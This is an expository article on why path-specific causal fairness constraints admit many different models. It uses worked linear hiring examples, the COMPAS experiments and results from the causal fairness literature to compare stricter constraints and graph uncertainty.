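# Underdetermination in causal fairness: why many models satisfy the same path-specific constraint, and how to choose among them

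## Path-specific fairness and how a model is fitted to it

In causal fairness, a branch of research on algorithmic fairness, whether a prediction is fair depends on how a protected attribute, such as sex or race, influenced it. In a hiring model, sex may lower women's scores along several paths at once: directly, through years of experience, and through gaps in employment that tend to follow childbirth. A path-specific fairness constraint classifies these paths as acceptable or unacceptable and requires that the attribute have no effect on the prediction along the unacceptable ones. Many models can meet the same constraint but give the same applicant different scores, so the constraint does not determine which model to use. This problem is called underdetermination.

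### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. For example, a hiring decision can be modeled with four variables. A is the applicant's sex, M is the applicant's qualifications, Y is the decision, and C is a baseline variable such as age, which sex does not cause. Arrows run from A to M, from M to Y, directly from A to Y, and from C to both M and Y. M is a mediator because part of A's influence on Y passes through it.

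Behind the graph stand structural equations, which compute each variable from its direct causes and a noise term (here U and V) for everything left out:

M = g(A, C, U)

Y = h(A, M, C, V)

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) treats such equations as assignments, so one starts from A and C, draws the noise, computes M, and then computes Y. It also points out that several systems of equations, with different graphs, can usually produce the same joint distribution. The graph is therefore partly an assumption, and data alone generally cannot determine it.

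An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from looking at the cases where the variable already has that value. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, illustrates the difference with the pressure gauge of an espresso machine. A low reading is evidence of low pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing it to zero doesn't change the pressure.

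Y(a) is the value Y would take if an intervention set A to a. For a person whose data we have already observed, this is a counterfactual. To compute it, we infer the noise terms from that person's data, replace the equation for A with A = a, and run the equations again with the same noise.

### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

To separate the routes one needs a stranger object, the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a′)). It is the outcome if A were a while M took the value it would have had if A were a′. Let a be female and a′ male. Then Y(a, M(a′)) is the decision on an applicant whom the employer treats as a woman but who has the qualifications that same applicant would have had as a man. Two effects follow:

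direct effect = E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

indirect effect = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a′))]

E is the average over the population. Adding the two lines cancels the middle term and gives the total effect of A on Y. In a hiring example from the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), men are hired with probability 9/12. Changing their sex to female while keeping the education and hobbies they had as men lowers the probability to 8/12, so the direct effect is −1/12.

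The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave these effects their graphical form. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001), he drew on a US appeals court's question of whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". His indirect effect differs slightly from the one above. It keeps A at a′ and changes only the mediator, which amounts to training men until their qualifications match those of women. Under that definition, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models but not in general.

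Linear models are the easiest to interpret. Suppose M = α₀ + α₁A + α₂C + U and Y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂M + β₃C + V. Then the direct effect is β₁ and the indirect effect is α₁β₂ (Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues, 2025, *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators*).

With more than one mediator, A can affect Y along more than two paths. To define a path-specific effect, an analyst picks a set of paths from A to Y. Along those paths, every variable responds as if A were a, and along all the others, as if A were still a′. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the average outcome. Direct and indirect effects are the special cases with one mediator.

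### Estimating an effect from data

Nobody can observe Y(a, M(a′)). Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, explain that no experiment on A and M corresponds to it either: finding out a person's M(a′) means setting A to a′, and that rules out setting it to a for the same person. Audit studies come close in one respect. Researchers send out identical résumés under white-sounding and Black-sounding names, so that the qualifications stay put while the employer's impression of race changes. A company with only past records has to rely on the mediation formula:

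direct effect = Σ (E[Y | a, m, c] − E[Y | a′, m, c]) · P(m | a′, c) · P(c)

The sum runs over all values m and c. It is the average gap in hiring rates between women and men with the same qualifications and baseline characteristics, with each level of qualification weighted by how common it is among men.

Everything on the right-hand side is an ordinary statistical quantity. A causal effect is identified when assumptions allow an analyst to rewrite it this way. The assumptions are demanding, and the first is that, given C, sex shares no unmeasured common cause with hiring or with qualifications. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, regard this as unproblematic for sex, which chance assigns at conception. Qualifications and hiring must also share no unmeasured common cause. This assumption could well fail, since a well-connected family may pay for a degree and also arrange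 the interview. Finally, the data must contain comparable women and men at each level of qualification.

The last assumption is that a person's outcome under a, at any fixed level of qualification, is independent of the qualifications that person would have under a′. This is a cross-world assumption, since it links two situations that can never both occur. *Balancing Weights for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025) illustrates that it may fail when A affects another variable that in turn affects both mediator and outcome. A career break for childcare would be one such variable. Robins and colleagues show that, without the assumption, the data in general yield only upper and lower bounds on the direct effect. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026) states that the no-confounding and cross-world assumptions are not testable. A path-specific fairness claim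 is therefore conditional on them, however large the dataset.

### Who decides which paths are forbidden

People have to judge which paths to allow and which to forbid, because this can't be calculated. In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) leave the choice to the user and expect it to need input from policymakers, legal experts or the general public.

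Which paths are forbidden also depends on the job, even if the graph and the data are identical. Nabi and Shpitser imagine a construction agency whose data include K, the applicant's number of children, and T, the result of a strength test. Sex affects both, K affects T, and both affect the decision. A construction job may reasonably require strength, so the path from sex through the test to the decision is allowed. The direct path is forbidden, and so is any influence of the number of children. For an accounting job, the strength test is irrelevant, so the path through it is forbidden too. Every path from sex to the decision is then forbidden, and the constraint requires that sex have no effect on the decision at all.

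In practice, US employment law helps decide which paths to allow. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful, but the employer may defend it by showing that its criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) uses this distinction to audit AI résumé screeners. It treats effects through education and work experience as allowed and effects through name and address as forbidden, and tests the screeners on 60,800 synthetic résumés in five occupations. The paper describes its sorting of the variables as one plausible choice among several.

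Kilbertus and colleagues describe two defaults for paths that nobody has judged fair or unfair. The sceptical default treats every path from the protected attribute as a problem unless it runs through a variable accepted as a justification. The benevolent default allows every path except those through a known proxy, such as a name. A path through hobbies listed on a résumé may well be allowed under one default but not the other.

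Such disagreement is different in kind from ignorance about the graph. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, insist on separating uncertainty about a hidden common cause, uncertainty about the direction of an arrow, and dispute over whether a known path is legitimate. For example, education can be a fair qualification in one account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another. Better data might help establish the direction of the arrows, but it is hard to see how it could settle which of these education ought to count as.

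### Fitting a model under the constraint

Suppose the paths are sorted, and only the direct one is forbidden. Let f(a, m, c) be the model's prediction. Putting f in place of the expected outcome in the mediation formula gives the direct effect of sex on the prediction, which is one number; call it PSE(f). Fitting a fair model is then a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise the fit of f to the data, subject to ε₁ ≤ PSE(f) ≤ ε₂

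The two bounds represent how much discrimination the user will tolerate. Nabi and colleagues consider bounds at or near zero the most relevant in practice.

*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) places the constraint on the prediction function itself and measures fit by a standard loss such as mean squared error. Nabi and Shpitser instead constrain a model of the data distribution. They maximise the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model, and so look for a "fair world" that stays close to the observed one. In the linear case of their problem, the direct effect is the coefficient on A, and forcing it to zero is the same as dropping A from the regression for Y.

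Outside the linear case, the two procedures give different results, as Nabi and Shpitser's experiment on the COMPAS data shows. The data cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial tool had scored for their risk of reoffending, and the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. For illustration, Nabi and Shpitser allowed the path from race through prior convictions and forbade the direct path from race. They measured the direct effect as an odds ratio, on which 1 means no effect. An unconstrained model, a flexible ensemble of regression trees, had an accuracy of 67.8% on test data and a direct effect of 1.3, meaning that changing a defendant's race from white to Black, with prior convictions as they were, multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. They then refitted the model, rejecting every draw in the fitting procedure that put the effect outside the range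 0.95 to 1.05, and accuracy fell to 66.4%. Removing race from the inputs instead lowered accuracy to 64.0%.

### Three problems that are easy to confuse

Sometimes the forbidden effect cannot be computed from the data, either because of a hidden common cause or because of which paths are forbidden. Suppose the construction agency could compute the effect under its original choice of paths, but now decides that children may count only insofar as they affect the strength test. To isolate the new forbidden effect, K would have to take its value under a where it enters the decision directly, and its value under a′ where it enters the test. Nabi and Benkeser call such a variable a recanting witness. Its presence makes the effect impossible to identify however much data the agency collects, even if it has measured every variable in the graph.

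When a path-specific effect can't be identified, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring the hidden cause or finding a reliable proxy for it, constraining a larger set of paths whose effect can be computed, or falling back on bounds. Constraining the larger set helps only if its effect is at least as big as the forbidden effect, which is true when all the paths in the set change the outcome in the same direction. They reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect can be computed, calling it "redefining success".

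A separate literature deals with models that predict equally well. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes predictive multiplicity as the case where many models reach nearly the same accuracy but conflict on individual people, so that one lender's model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would have granted. This set of models is defined by accuracy, and its members need not satisfy a fairness constraint. However, *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) reports a finding by Long and colleagues that imposing group-level fairness metrics can make individual predictions more arbitrary.

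Underdetermination in causal fairness concerns models that satisfy the same fairness constraint, even if their accuracy differs. In the COMPAS experiment, both the constrained model and the model without race as an input keep the direct effect of race inside the permitted range. The second does so when judged by its own predictions, because its output cannot change with race when prior convictions are held fixed. The two models' accuracies on the test data differ by 2.4 percentage points, so they must predict different outcomes for some defendants. Complete data and an agreed causal graph would not remove these differences, since a bound on one average effect leaves most of the prediction function unconstrained. Solving the optimisation problem gives a single model by selecting the admissible one with the best fit, a criterion that is not part of the fairness constraint.

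## Why one constraint admits many models

A path-specific constraint is usually a single equation, while even a simple prediction formula has several weights to set. This leaves some freedom in choosing the weights, which is easiest to see in a linear example small enough to work through by hand.

### The hiring example

Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, with equal numbers of each. C is age, on a scale with mean 0, and is independent of sex. M measures qualifications, and Y is the rating that a company's managers gave each past applicant:

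M = 2A + C + U

Y = A + C + M + V

The noise terms U and V have mean 0 and are independent of each other and of A and C. Being a man adds 1 point to the rating directly. It also adds 2 points of qualifications, each worth 1 point of rating. Suppose the company forbids both A→Y and A→M→Y as unfair. The effect to remove is then 1 + 2·1 = 3 points, which is the total effect of sex on the rating.

The company wants a linear prediction of the form a + αA + cC + mM. Changing A from 0 to 1 moves this prediction by α directly and by 2m through qualifications, so the constraint is

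α + 2m = 0

The constraint is one equation in four unknowns, so once α equals −2m, the company can choose any values for a, c and m. The best unconstrained formula, A + C + M, violates the constraint because α + 2m = 3. The table compares this formula with three that satisfy the constraint and whose average prediction, 1.5, equals the average rating. Person P is a man with C = 0 and M = 5, and person Q is a woman with C = 1 and M = 1.

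| Model | P's score | Q's score | Who gets a single job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + C + M (unconstrained) | 6 | 2 | P |
| 1.5 + C | 1.5 | 2.5 | Q |
| 1.5 + 2C | 1.5 | 3.5 | Q |
| 1.5 − 2A + C + M | 4.5 | 3.5 | P |

All three admissible models remove the forbidden effect completely, but who gets the job depends on which one the company uses. If the company instead hires everyone who scores above 3, it hires neither applicant under 1.5 + C, only Q under 1.5 + 2C, and both under 1.5 − 2A + C + M.

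A careful analyst could arrive at any of the three. Deleting A and M from the unconstrained formula and resetting the constant gives 1.5 + C. Refitting the ratings on C alone gives 1.5 + 2C, because C also affects the rating through qualifications and its weight now includes both effects. Keeping qualifications but subtracting the 2 points that men gain because of their sex gives 1.5 − 2A + C + M.

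### The shape of the admissible set

Substituting α = −2m puts every admissible linear model in the same form:

a + cC + m(M − 2A)

The quantity M − 2A is the part of an applicant's qualifications that sex does not affect. It is 3 for P and 1 for Q. Since C and M − 2A both average zero, a is the average prediction, and requiring the right average fixes it at 1.5. The remaining models form a plane, with one model for each pair of values of c and m. P scores 1.5 + 3m and Q scores 1.5 + c + m, so the line c = 2m divides the plane into a half where the company hires P (c < 2m) and a half where it hires Q (c > 2m).

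Even when a model must also have the correct average, the constraint allows any pair of scores for P and Q. For example, 1.5 + A + 9C − 0.5M gives P a 0 and Q a 10. Nobody would want to use this model, since being qualified lowers a person's score, but the effect of sex on its predictions is exactly zero. A model that gives everyone 1.5 is also admissible.

Averaging two admissible models also gives an admissible model. The average of 1.5 + 2C and 1.5 − 2A + C + M, for example, gives P a score of 3 and Q a score of 3.5. A company could therefore move gradually from the first model to the second, raising P's score from 1.5 to 4.5, without breaking the constraint at any point. Allowing a small tolerance around zero, as applied work often does, admits even more models.

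How much this freedom matters depends on the inputs to the prediction. Kilbertus and colleagues consider a case with two inputs, a proxy for the protected attribute and a feature X that rises by β for each unit of the proxy. Blocking the proxy's influence requires a prediction of the form λ(X − β·proxy), with λ free. All positive values of λ rank the applicants identically, so the choice among them doesn't matter to an employer who needs only a ranking. In the hiring example, the prediction combines C and M − 2A, and their relative weight determines who ranks first. Each further input would add another free weight.

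The constraint also admits nonlinear models. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, if the proxy affects X additively and linearly, any function of the adjusted feature is free of the proxy's influence. By the same reasoning, any function of C and M − 2A satisfies the constraint in the hiring example, including one that rises with qualifications up to some level and then falls. Other models satisfy the constraint because their effects on different people cancel out. In 1.5 + C + A·C, being a man raises the scores of older applicants and lowers those of younger ones, and the average effect is zero. The stricter constraints in the next section can exclude such models.

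### One best model for each objective

A large admissible set may still contain a single best model. *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* (Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues, 2024) defines the constrained optimum as the admissible function with the lowest risk (average loss).

In the hiring example, take squared error as the loss. Written in terms of its ultimate causes, the rating is 3A + 2C + U + V, and an admissible prediction is a + (c + m)C + mU. The mean squared error is therefore

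2.25 + (a − 1.5)² + (2 − c − m)²·Var(C) + (1 − m)²·Var(U) + Var(V)

The three squared terms are all zero only when a = 1.5, m = 1 and c = 1, so 1.5 − 2A + C + M is the unique least-squares solution under the constraint. If C, U and V all have variance 1, its error is 3.25, against 4.25 for 1.5 + 2C and 5.25 for 1.5 + C. The unconstrained formula has an error of 1. The constraint adds 2.25 because men's ratings are 3 points higher on average, and a prediction that ignores this is 1.5 points too low for men and 1.5 too high for women.

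Could a non-linear model do better? Nabi and Benkeser derive the best admissible function under squared error without assuming any particular shape:

best admissible prediction = unconstrained prediction − effect × D / E[D²]

Here D, the gradient of the constraint, measures how much the forbidden effect changes when a given person's prediction changes. In the hiring example, D is 2 for every man and −2 for every woman, so E[D²] is 4. With an effect of 3, the formula subtracts 1.5 from each man's prediction and adds 1.5 to each woman's. This turns A + C + M into 1.5 − 2A + C + M, and no other function of sex, age and qualifications that satisfies the constraint does better.

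Uniqueness depends on choices made before fitting, such as which weights may vary. Suppose the company excludes sex as an input. Then α = 0, the constraint forces m = 0 as well, and least squares picks 1.5 + 2C. If the company also fixes the weight of C at its original value of 1, only 1.5 + C is left. Each model in the table is therefore the least-squares optimum for some set of adjustable weights, and Q replaces P as the optimum once A is removed from the formula. Kilbertus and colleagues make the general point that when a feature carries both acceptable and unacceptable influence, a predictor without access to the protected attribute cannot subtract the unacceptable part, so it has to drop the whole feature.

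The choice of loss also affects the model. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common alternative to squared error is log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Nabi and Benkeser show that under log loss each person's adjustment is also multiplied by f(1 − f), where f is the person's final predicted probability. If two people have the same D but final predictions of 0.5 and 0.9, their adjustments are equal under squared error, but under log loss the first is almost three times the second. Two lenders with the same data, graph and constraint could score the same borrower differently if their software minimises different losses.

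The optimal model also need not be the one people would find most natural. In another example from Nabi and Benkeser, C is spread evenly between −2 and 2, the group with A = 1 is more common at high values of C, and the unconstrained prediction is 0.5 + 0.2C + 0.75A. The obvious correction, using 0.5 + 0.2C for everybody, removes the effect but changes the predictions by a mean squared difference of 0.28, compared with only 0.10 for the optimal correction. At C = 2, however, the optimal correction gives a score of about 2.0 to someone with A = 0 and 1.5 to someone with A = 1, while the obvious correction gives both of them 0.9. The optimal correction removes the effect on average because larger gaps favoring A = 0 at the extremes of C balance smaller gaps favoring A = 1 near the middle. An applicant might object to these gaps, which the least-squares criterion does not account for.

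### A demonstration with two mediators

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, demonstrate underdetermination on a larger linear model, which adds a second mediator L. Leaving out the constants, its equations are

M = θ(A→M)·A + θ(C→M)·C + noise

L = θ(A→L)·A + θ(C→L)·C + θ(M→L)·M + noise

Y = θ(A→Y)·A + θ(C→Y)·C + θ(M→Y)·M + θ(L→Y)·L + noise

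The direct path from A to Y is forbidden, and so are the paths that leave A through M. The path A→L→Y is allowed. The forbidden effect is

θ(A→Y) + θ(A→M)·[θ(M→Y) + θ(L→Y)·θ(M→L)]

Only five of the model's nine links appear in this expression, so the constraint does not directly restrict C→M, C→L, C→Y or A→L.

Tang and colleagues simulate data from the model and refit it under two published constraints. The first, which they take from Kilbertus and colleagues, sets both θ(A→Y) and the expression in square brackets to zero, and they present two different sets of fitted coefficients for it. The second, from Nabi and Shpitser, bounds the forbidden effect as a whole, and Tang and colleagues meet it by setting θ(A→Y) and θ(A→M) to zero. Both versions make the forbidden effect zero, but neither includes solutions like 1.5 − 2A + C + M, in which a negative direct weight cancels an effect that still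 runs through the mediator.

The fitted coefficients differ from one another and from the true values. The coefficient on C→Y changes by different amounts in different fits, although nobody had objected to that link. Tang and colleagues see no obvious reason to prefer any one of these values.

The hiring example shows why refitting can change a link that the constraint doesn't restrict. Suppose U and V both have variance 1. If we delete A from the equation for the rating and refit, the weight of M rises from 1 to 1.25, because qualifications now partly act as a proxy for sex, and the weight of C falls from 1 to 0.75 to compensate. If we also delete M, the weight of C rises to 2. The constraint doesn't involve C, but C is correlated with M, and the regression redistributes the weights among the remaining inputs.

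Models with different coefficients can still produce the same scores, though, and the scores are what matter to applicants. The fit with weights 0.75 and 1.25 would still pass on an effect of sex if the company gave it each applicant's real qualifications. Nabi and Shpitser's method therefore averages over the qualifications that people would have in the fair world, which here are 1 + C on average. The result is 0.25 + 0.75C + 1.25(1 + C), or 1.5 + 2C, which is the same model that refitting on C alone produces, even though the fitted coefficients differ. In the larger simulation the predictions do differ, because the fits under the Kilbertus constraint use each person's own M and L, while the fit under the Nabi–Shpitser constraint averages over both.

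Tang and colleagues explain the two sets of coefficients under the Kilbertus constraint by stating that the constrained optimisation "does not yield a unique solution". Many sets of coefficients clearly satisfy the constraint, but it is doubtful that more than one is optimal. If θ(M→L) is fixed at some value t, the constraint requires M and L to enter the equation for Y only in the combination L − tM, and finding the remaining coefficients is ordinary regression, which has one solution. That leaves only t to search over. The fit may have several peaks as t varies, but two sets of coefficients are both optimal only if they fit exactly equally well. Otherwise, the search that produced the worse-fitting set stopped too early.

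### How products of coefficients create several optima

Such stopping places arise because the effect along a path in a linear model is a product of weights, which is zero if any weight is zero. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) extends path-specific fairness to continuous attributes such as age, and describes two ways to block the path from a defendant's age through prior offences to a risk score. One is to build a predictor that does not respond to prior offences. The other is to predict from a generated version of the recorded offences that does not respond to age. In the hiring example, with the direct link deleted and the other weights kept, ignoring qualifications gives 1.5 + C, and Q gets the job. Replacing M with M − 2A gives 1.5 − 2A + C + M, and P gets the job.

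A fitting procedure that can change both links can satisfy the constraint by removing either one. Suppose the company deletes A from the equation for the rating and refits both equations by maximum likelihood, assuming normally distributed noise. Let k be the weight of sex in the equation for qualifications and m the weight of qualifications in the equation for the rating. The constraint is now k·m = 0. On a graph of k against m, the fits that satisfy it form a cross made up of the lines k = 0 and m = 0. Each line has its own best-fitting point. An optimiser can't move from one of these points to the other without breaking the constraint unless it passes through the centre, where both weights are zero and the fit is worse than at either point. A method that improves the fit in small steps will therefore stay on whichever line it reaches first.

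Which of the two points fits better depends on the noise, because the likelihood is higher when the product of the two equations' error variances is smaller. When U and V both have variance 1, that product is 2.25 for k = 0 and 4.25 for m = 0, so the best fit cuts the link from sex to qualifications. If the variance of U drops to 0.1, the products are about 1.13 and 0.34, and the best fit cuts the link from qualifications to the rating. The two points tie only when the variance of U is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. This example therefore always has two local optima, though the global optimum is almost always unique. Which one is best depends on how closely sex and age predict qualifications, and that has no obvious bearing on which link is the unfair one.

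The difficulty is practical as well. In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi and colleagues note that likelihoods are not in general convex, that path-specific constraints are complicated nonlinear functions of the data distribution, and that the available software does not always find good local optima. Their remedy, which applies when the direct path is among the forbidden ones, is to rewrite the regression so that the whole forbidden effect appears as one coefficient. For the hiring example the rewritten formula is

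a + wA + cC + m(M − 2A)

where w equals α + 2m. Setting w to zero leaves an ordinary regression on C and M − 2A, with a single optimum. The two competing solutions in the previous paragraphs thus came from how the company had parameterised the problem, since it had deleted A from one equation and let the constraint act on a product.

The problem returns with more flexible models. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) points out that constrained training is usually non-convex for neural networks, and that there is no straightforward way to project a network onto the set of fair ones. Requiring an average effect to be zero is still a linear condition on the predictions, but the predictions are not linear in the network's weights. Two training runs with the same data, loss and constraint can therefore end at different admissible networks because they started from different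 random weights.

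## What stricter fairness constraints settle

In the hiring example, requiring that sex have no total effect on the score leaves the company free to choose c, the weight of age, and m, the weight of the sex-adjusted qualifications M − 2A. This requirement restricts only the sum of the effects along different paths, averaged over everyone, and researchers have proposed several stricter ones. Each excludes some models, and one excludes nearly every model that anybody would want to use, but none gives a reason for choosing between 1.5 + C and 1.5 + 2C.

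### Blocking each path and withholding the attribute

The constraint α + 2m = 0 restricts only the sum of the two effects of sex, so one can offset the other, as in 1.5 − 2A + C + M. Someone who objects to this can require that each forbidden path have no effect by itself. That gives two equations, α = 0 and 2m = 0, which only models of the form a + cC satisfy. These include both 1.5 + C and 1.5 + 2C, so the stricter constraint still doesn't determine c.

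Kilbertus and colleagues define requirements of both kinds. Any path from the protected attribute through a proxy to the prediction violates their path-based criterion. Their overall criterion requires only that the distribution of predictions stay the same when someone intervenes on the proxy. They call a violation of the path-based criterion "potential" discrimination because the effects of different paths may cancel. They design their training procedure to produce this cancellation so that the predictor can keep using features that the proxy has influenced.

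It is not entirely clear which models the path-based requirement excludes. Edström and colleagues require the effect along each forbidden path to be zero for every individual, which means that at least one arrow on the path must be missing from the graph of the prediction procedure. But one of their ways of removing an arrow, replacing M with M − 2A before scoring, gives exactly the same scores as the formula 1.5 − 2A + C + M. That formula fails the requirement if one treats A and M as separate inputs and traces the path through each.

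Whether the cancellation is objectionable depends on whom one compares. If a woman and a man both have C = 0 and M = 3, the adjusted model gives her 4.5 and him 2.5. If we treat sex itself as the proxy, this violates the criterion that Kilbertus and colleagues call individual proxy discrimination, which requires identical predictions for people with identical features. But if the same woman had been a man, she would have had M = 5 and still scored 4.5. The model therefore violates one notion of "individual fairness" and satisfies another.

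Barring the model from using A as an input sets α = 0, which forces m to zero and so also leaves only a + cC. Any positive c ranks applicants by age, so Q gets a single job ahead of P, while a negative c would give it to P. The size of c also matters if the company hires everyone above a fixed score. If the company forbade only the direct path, barring A would leave both c and m free.

Withholding the attribute can also prevent a company from correcting biased data. In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2026) consider a college where each applicant's grade equals their ability plus a bias that depends on their group. The college can subtract the bias only if it knows the applicant's group.

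### Zero effect for every subgroup and every person

An effect can average zero and still be large for particular people. This cannot happen in the linear models of the hiring example, because changing a person's sex changes the score by α + 2m for everyone. Requiring a zero effect in every subgroup therefore excludes none of the three admissible models, but it does exclude some models that use different formulas for women and men. The table shows which requirements four such models meet, assuming that C is distributed symmetrically around zero.

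| Women's score | Men's score | Zero effect on average | Zero average effect at every age | Same distribution of scores | Zero effect for every person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 + C | 1.5 + 2C | yes | no | no | no |
| 1.5 + C | 1.5 − C | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1.5 + C | M − 0.5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 1.5 + C + M | −0.5 + C + M | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The requirement about distributions is a simple case of interventional fairness. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) states interventional fairness for an employer who may legitimately use certain features, such as a strength test for a physically demanding job. At each fixed value of those features, the distribution of predictions must be the same whichever value an intervention gives the protected attribute. This is a group-level requirement, so it can hold even when individual scores depend on sex. In the second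 row, scores rise with age for women and fall with age for men, so almost everybody's score would change with their sex, but the overall distribution would not. The third row scores men on qualifications and women on age alone. The average effect of sex within each age group is zero, though a well-qualified woman would have scored higher as a man.

The constraint in the last column excludes all such cases. It requires that a woman with qualifications M receive the score she would have received as a man with qualifications M + 2. The company can choose any formula for women, but must then apply the same formula to men after subtracting 2 from their qualifications. Any function of C and M − 2A passes, including all three of the company's original models.

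To apply this requirement, the company must know what each woman's qualifications would have been if she were a man. Here it does, because sex adds exactly 2 points for everybody. In *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020) regard such functional assumptions as impractical. They instead use the data to estimate an upper bound on the probability of individual unfairness, and train the classifier to keep this bound close to zero. A bound near zero guarantees that the true probability is also small, even though nobody can observe the counterfactuals.

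### Fairness under several causal graphs

Experts may disagree about the causal model, and a cautious company might want a score that is fair whichever of them is right. Suppose one expert estimates that being a man adds 2 points of qualifications and another estimates 1 point. The company then has to satisfy both α + 2m = 0 and α + m = 0, which is possible only if α and m are both zero. The score is then a + cC again. If C were willingness to travel, for example, instead of age, and a third expert believed that sex affects it, a third equation would set c to zero as well, and everyone would get the same score.

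*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a general difficulty. Each additional causal model has its own counterfactuals and so adds its own constraints, and in the limit only constant classifiers are fair under all the models. When the counterfactuals are random, two models may be enough to rule out all but constant classifiers. The number of candidate models also grows quickly with the number of variables, and *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of possible causal graphs on just ten variables at 4.2 × 10¹⁸.

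Russell and colleagues count disputes about which paths are legitimate among the disagreements that their method can combine. But satisfying both sides can require a restriction that neither asked for. Suppose one manager forbids only the direct effect of sex (α = 0), while another wants the total effect to be zero (α = −2m). The first would let the company use qualifications as they stand, and the second would let it use them after an adjustment. A model that satisfies both managers has to ignore qualifications.

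Russell and colleagues relax the requirement so that some useful classifiers can still meet it. Changing a person's protected attribute may alter the prediction by up to ε, and this limit must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. In training, they add a penalty for each causal model under which the change exceeds ε, and look for the smallest penalty weight that achieves the required fairness. With ε = 0.5, the company in the hiring example could use 1.25 − 1.5A + C + M. Being a man raises this score by 0.5 if the first expert is right and lowers it by 0.5 if the second is. Qualifications have their full weight again. A modest tolerance thus restores most of the freedom that the exact version removed, but the company must also justify its choice of ε.

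Chikahara starts from a graph in which the data leave the direction of some arrows open. The variables to adjust for when estimating the effect may depend on those directions. His method first groups variables into clusters to make the graph easier to learn. It then lists the possible sets of adjustment variables and penalises the worst unfairness found across them. The method assumes no hidden common causes. It also uses the group-level requirement, because analysts can compute interventional distributions from partial knowledge of the graph. It is therefore robust to uncertainty about the graph but gives individuals less protection.

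An audit by Valério and colleagues shows how much such results depend on the analyst's assumptions. They generated data on 1,000 people, trained three classifiers, and measured how much each person's counterfactual score varied across the graphs that a search algorithm found plausible. For logistic regression, the average variance was 0.0126 with no background assumptions and 0.0006 once they specified that the protected attribute comes before the other variables. It fell to 0.0001 when they also ruled out an arrow from the attribute to one of the features. But ruling out that arrow also lowered the measured unfairness, so a narrow range of answers may only reflect a strong assumption.

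Even when the graph is settled, a hidden common cause can make the forbidden effect impossible to compute from the data. Partial identification then gives a range for the effect. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) estimate this range by simulation for categorical data. They prove that hidden variables with a limited number of states can reproduce any observed distribution together with the effect of interest. Their algorithm draws many sets of structural equations and distributions for the hidden variables that fit the data, and computes the effect under each.

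Rho and colleagues applied the method to the COMPAS risk scores, and several of the ranges were wide. The direct effect of being over 30 rather than under 30 on the probability of a high score was between −23.5 and +0.1 percentage points. The indirect effect of being male was between −5.8 and +17.4 points. They use these ranges to audit a score rather than to train one.

Using a range as a training constraint can either narrow or widen the choice of models. Suppose the company knows only that being a man adds between 1 and 3 points of qualifications. If it requires the effect to be zero for every value in this range, m must be zero. If it objects only when the range of possible effects excludes zero, then with m = 1 any α from −3 to −1 is acceptable. The company then has more models to choose from than when it knew the exact figure.

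### When only a constant decision is left

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove that one form of path-specific fairness can rule out almost every policy. In their example, a college sees only each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect the score partly through academic preparation and partly through factors such as access to test coaching. The college forbids race from affecting admission through the coaching path. Among applicants with the same race and score, the proportion admitted must be what it would have been if their race had been different along that path.

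The theorem assumes a finite number of applicant profiles, each with positive probability. Let Z be a part of an applicant's data that would not change if their race changed along the forbidden paths. The key condition is that an applicant with any given profile would have had some chance of having any other profile with the same Z if they had belonged to another group. Every fair policy must then depend on Z alone. In the college example, nothing the college sees can serve as Z, so it has to admit everyone with the same probability.

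The proof is short. Suppose the highest admission probability is 0.9, and applicants from one group with high scores receive it. Had they belonged to the other group, say 70% of them would have scored high and 30% low. Fairness requires

0.9 = 0.7 × (rate for high scorers in the other group) + 0.3 × (rate for low scorers in the other group)

Neither rate can exceed 0.9, so both must equal 0.9. The admission probability for low scorers in the original group must also be an average of the other group's rates, which are all 0.9. Everyone therefore has an admission probability of 0.9, or whatever lower figure the number of places allows.

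If the college also knows applicants' ages, and race does not affect age, it may admit people by age but still not by test score. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider this a largely unintended consequence of the mathematics. In the hiring example, a + cC is the same kind of rule.

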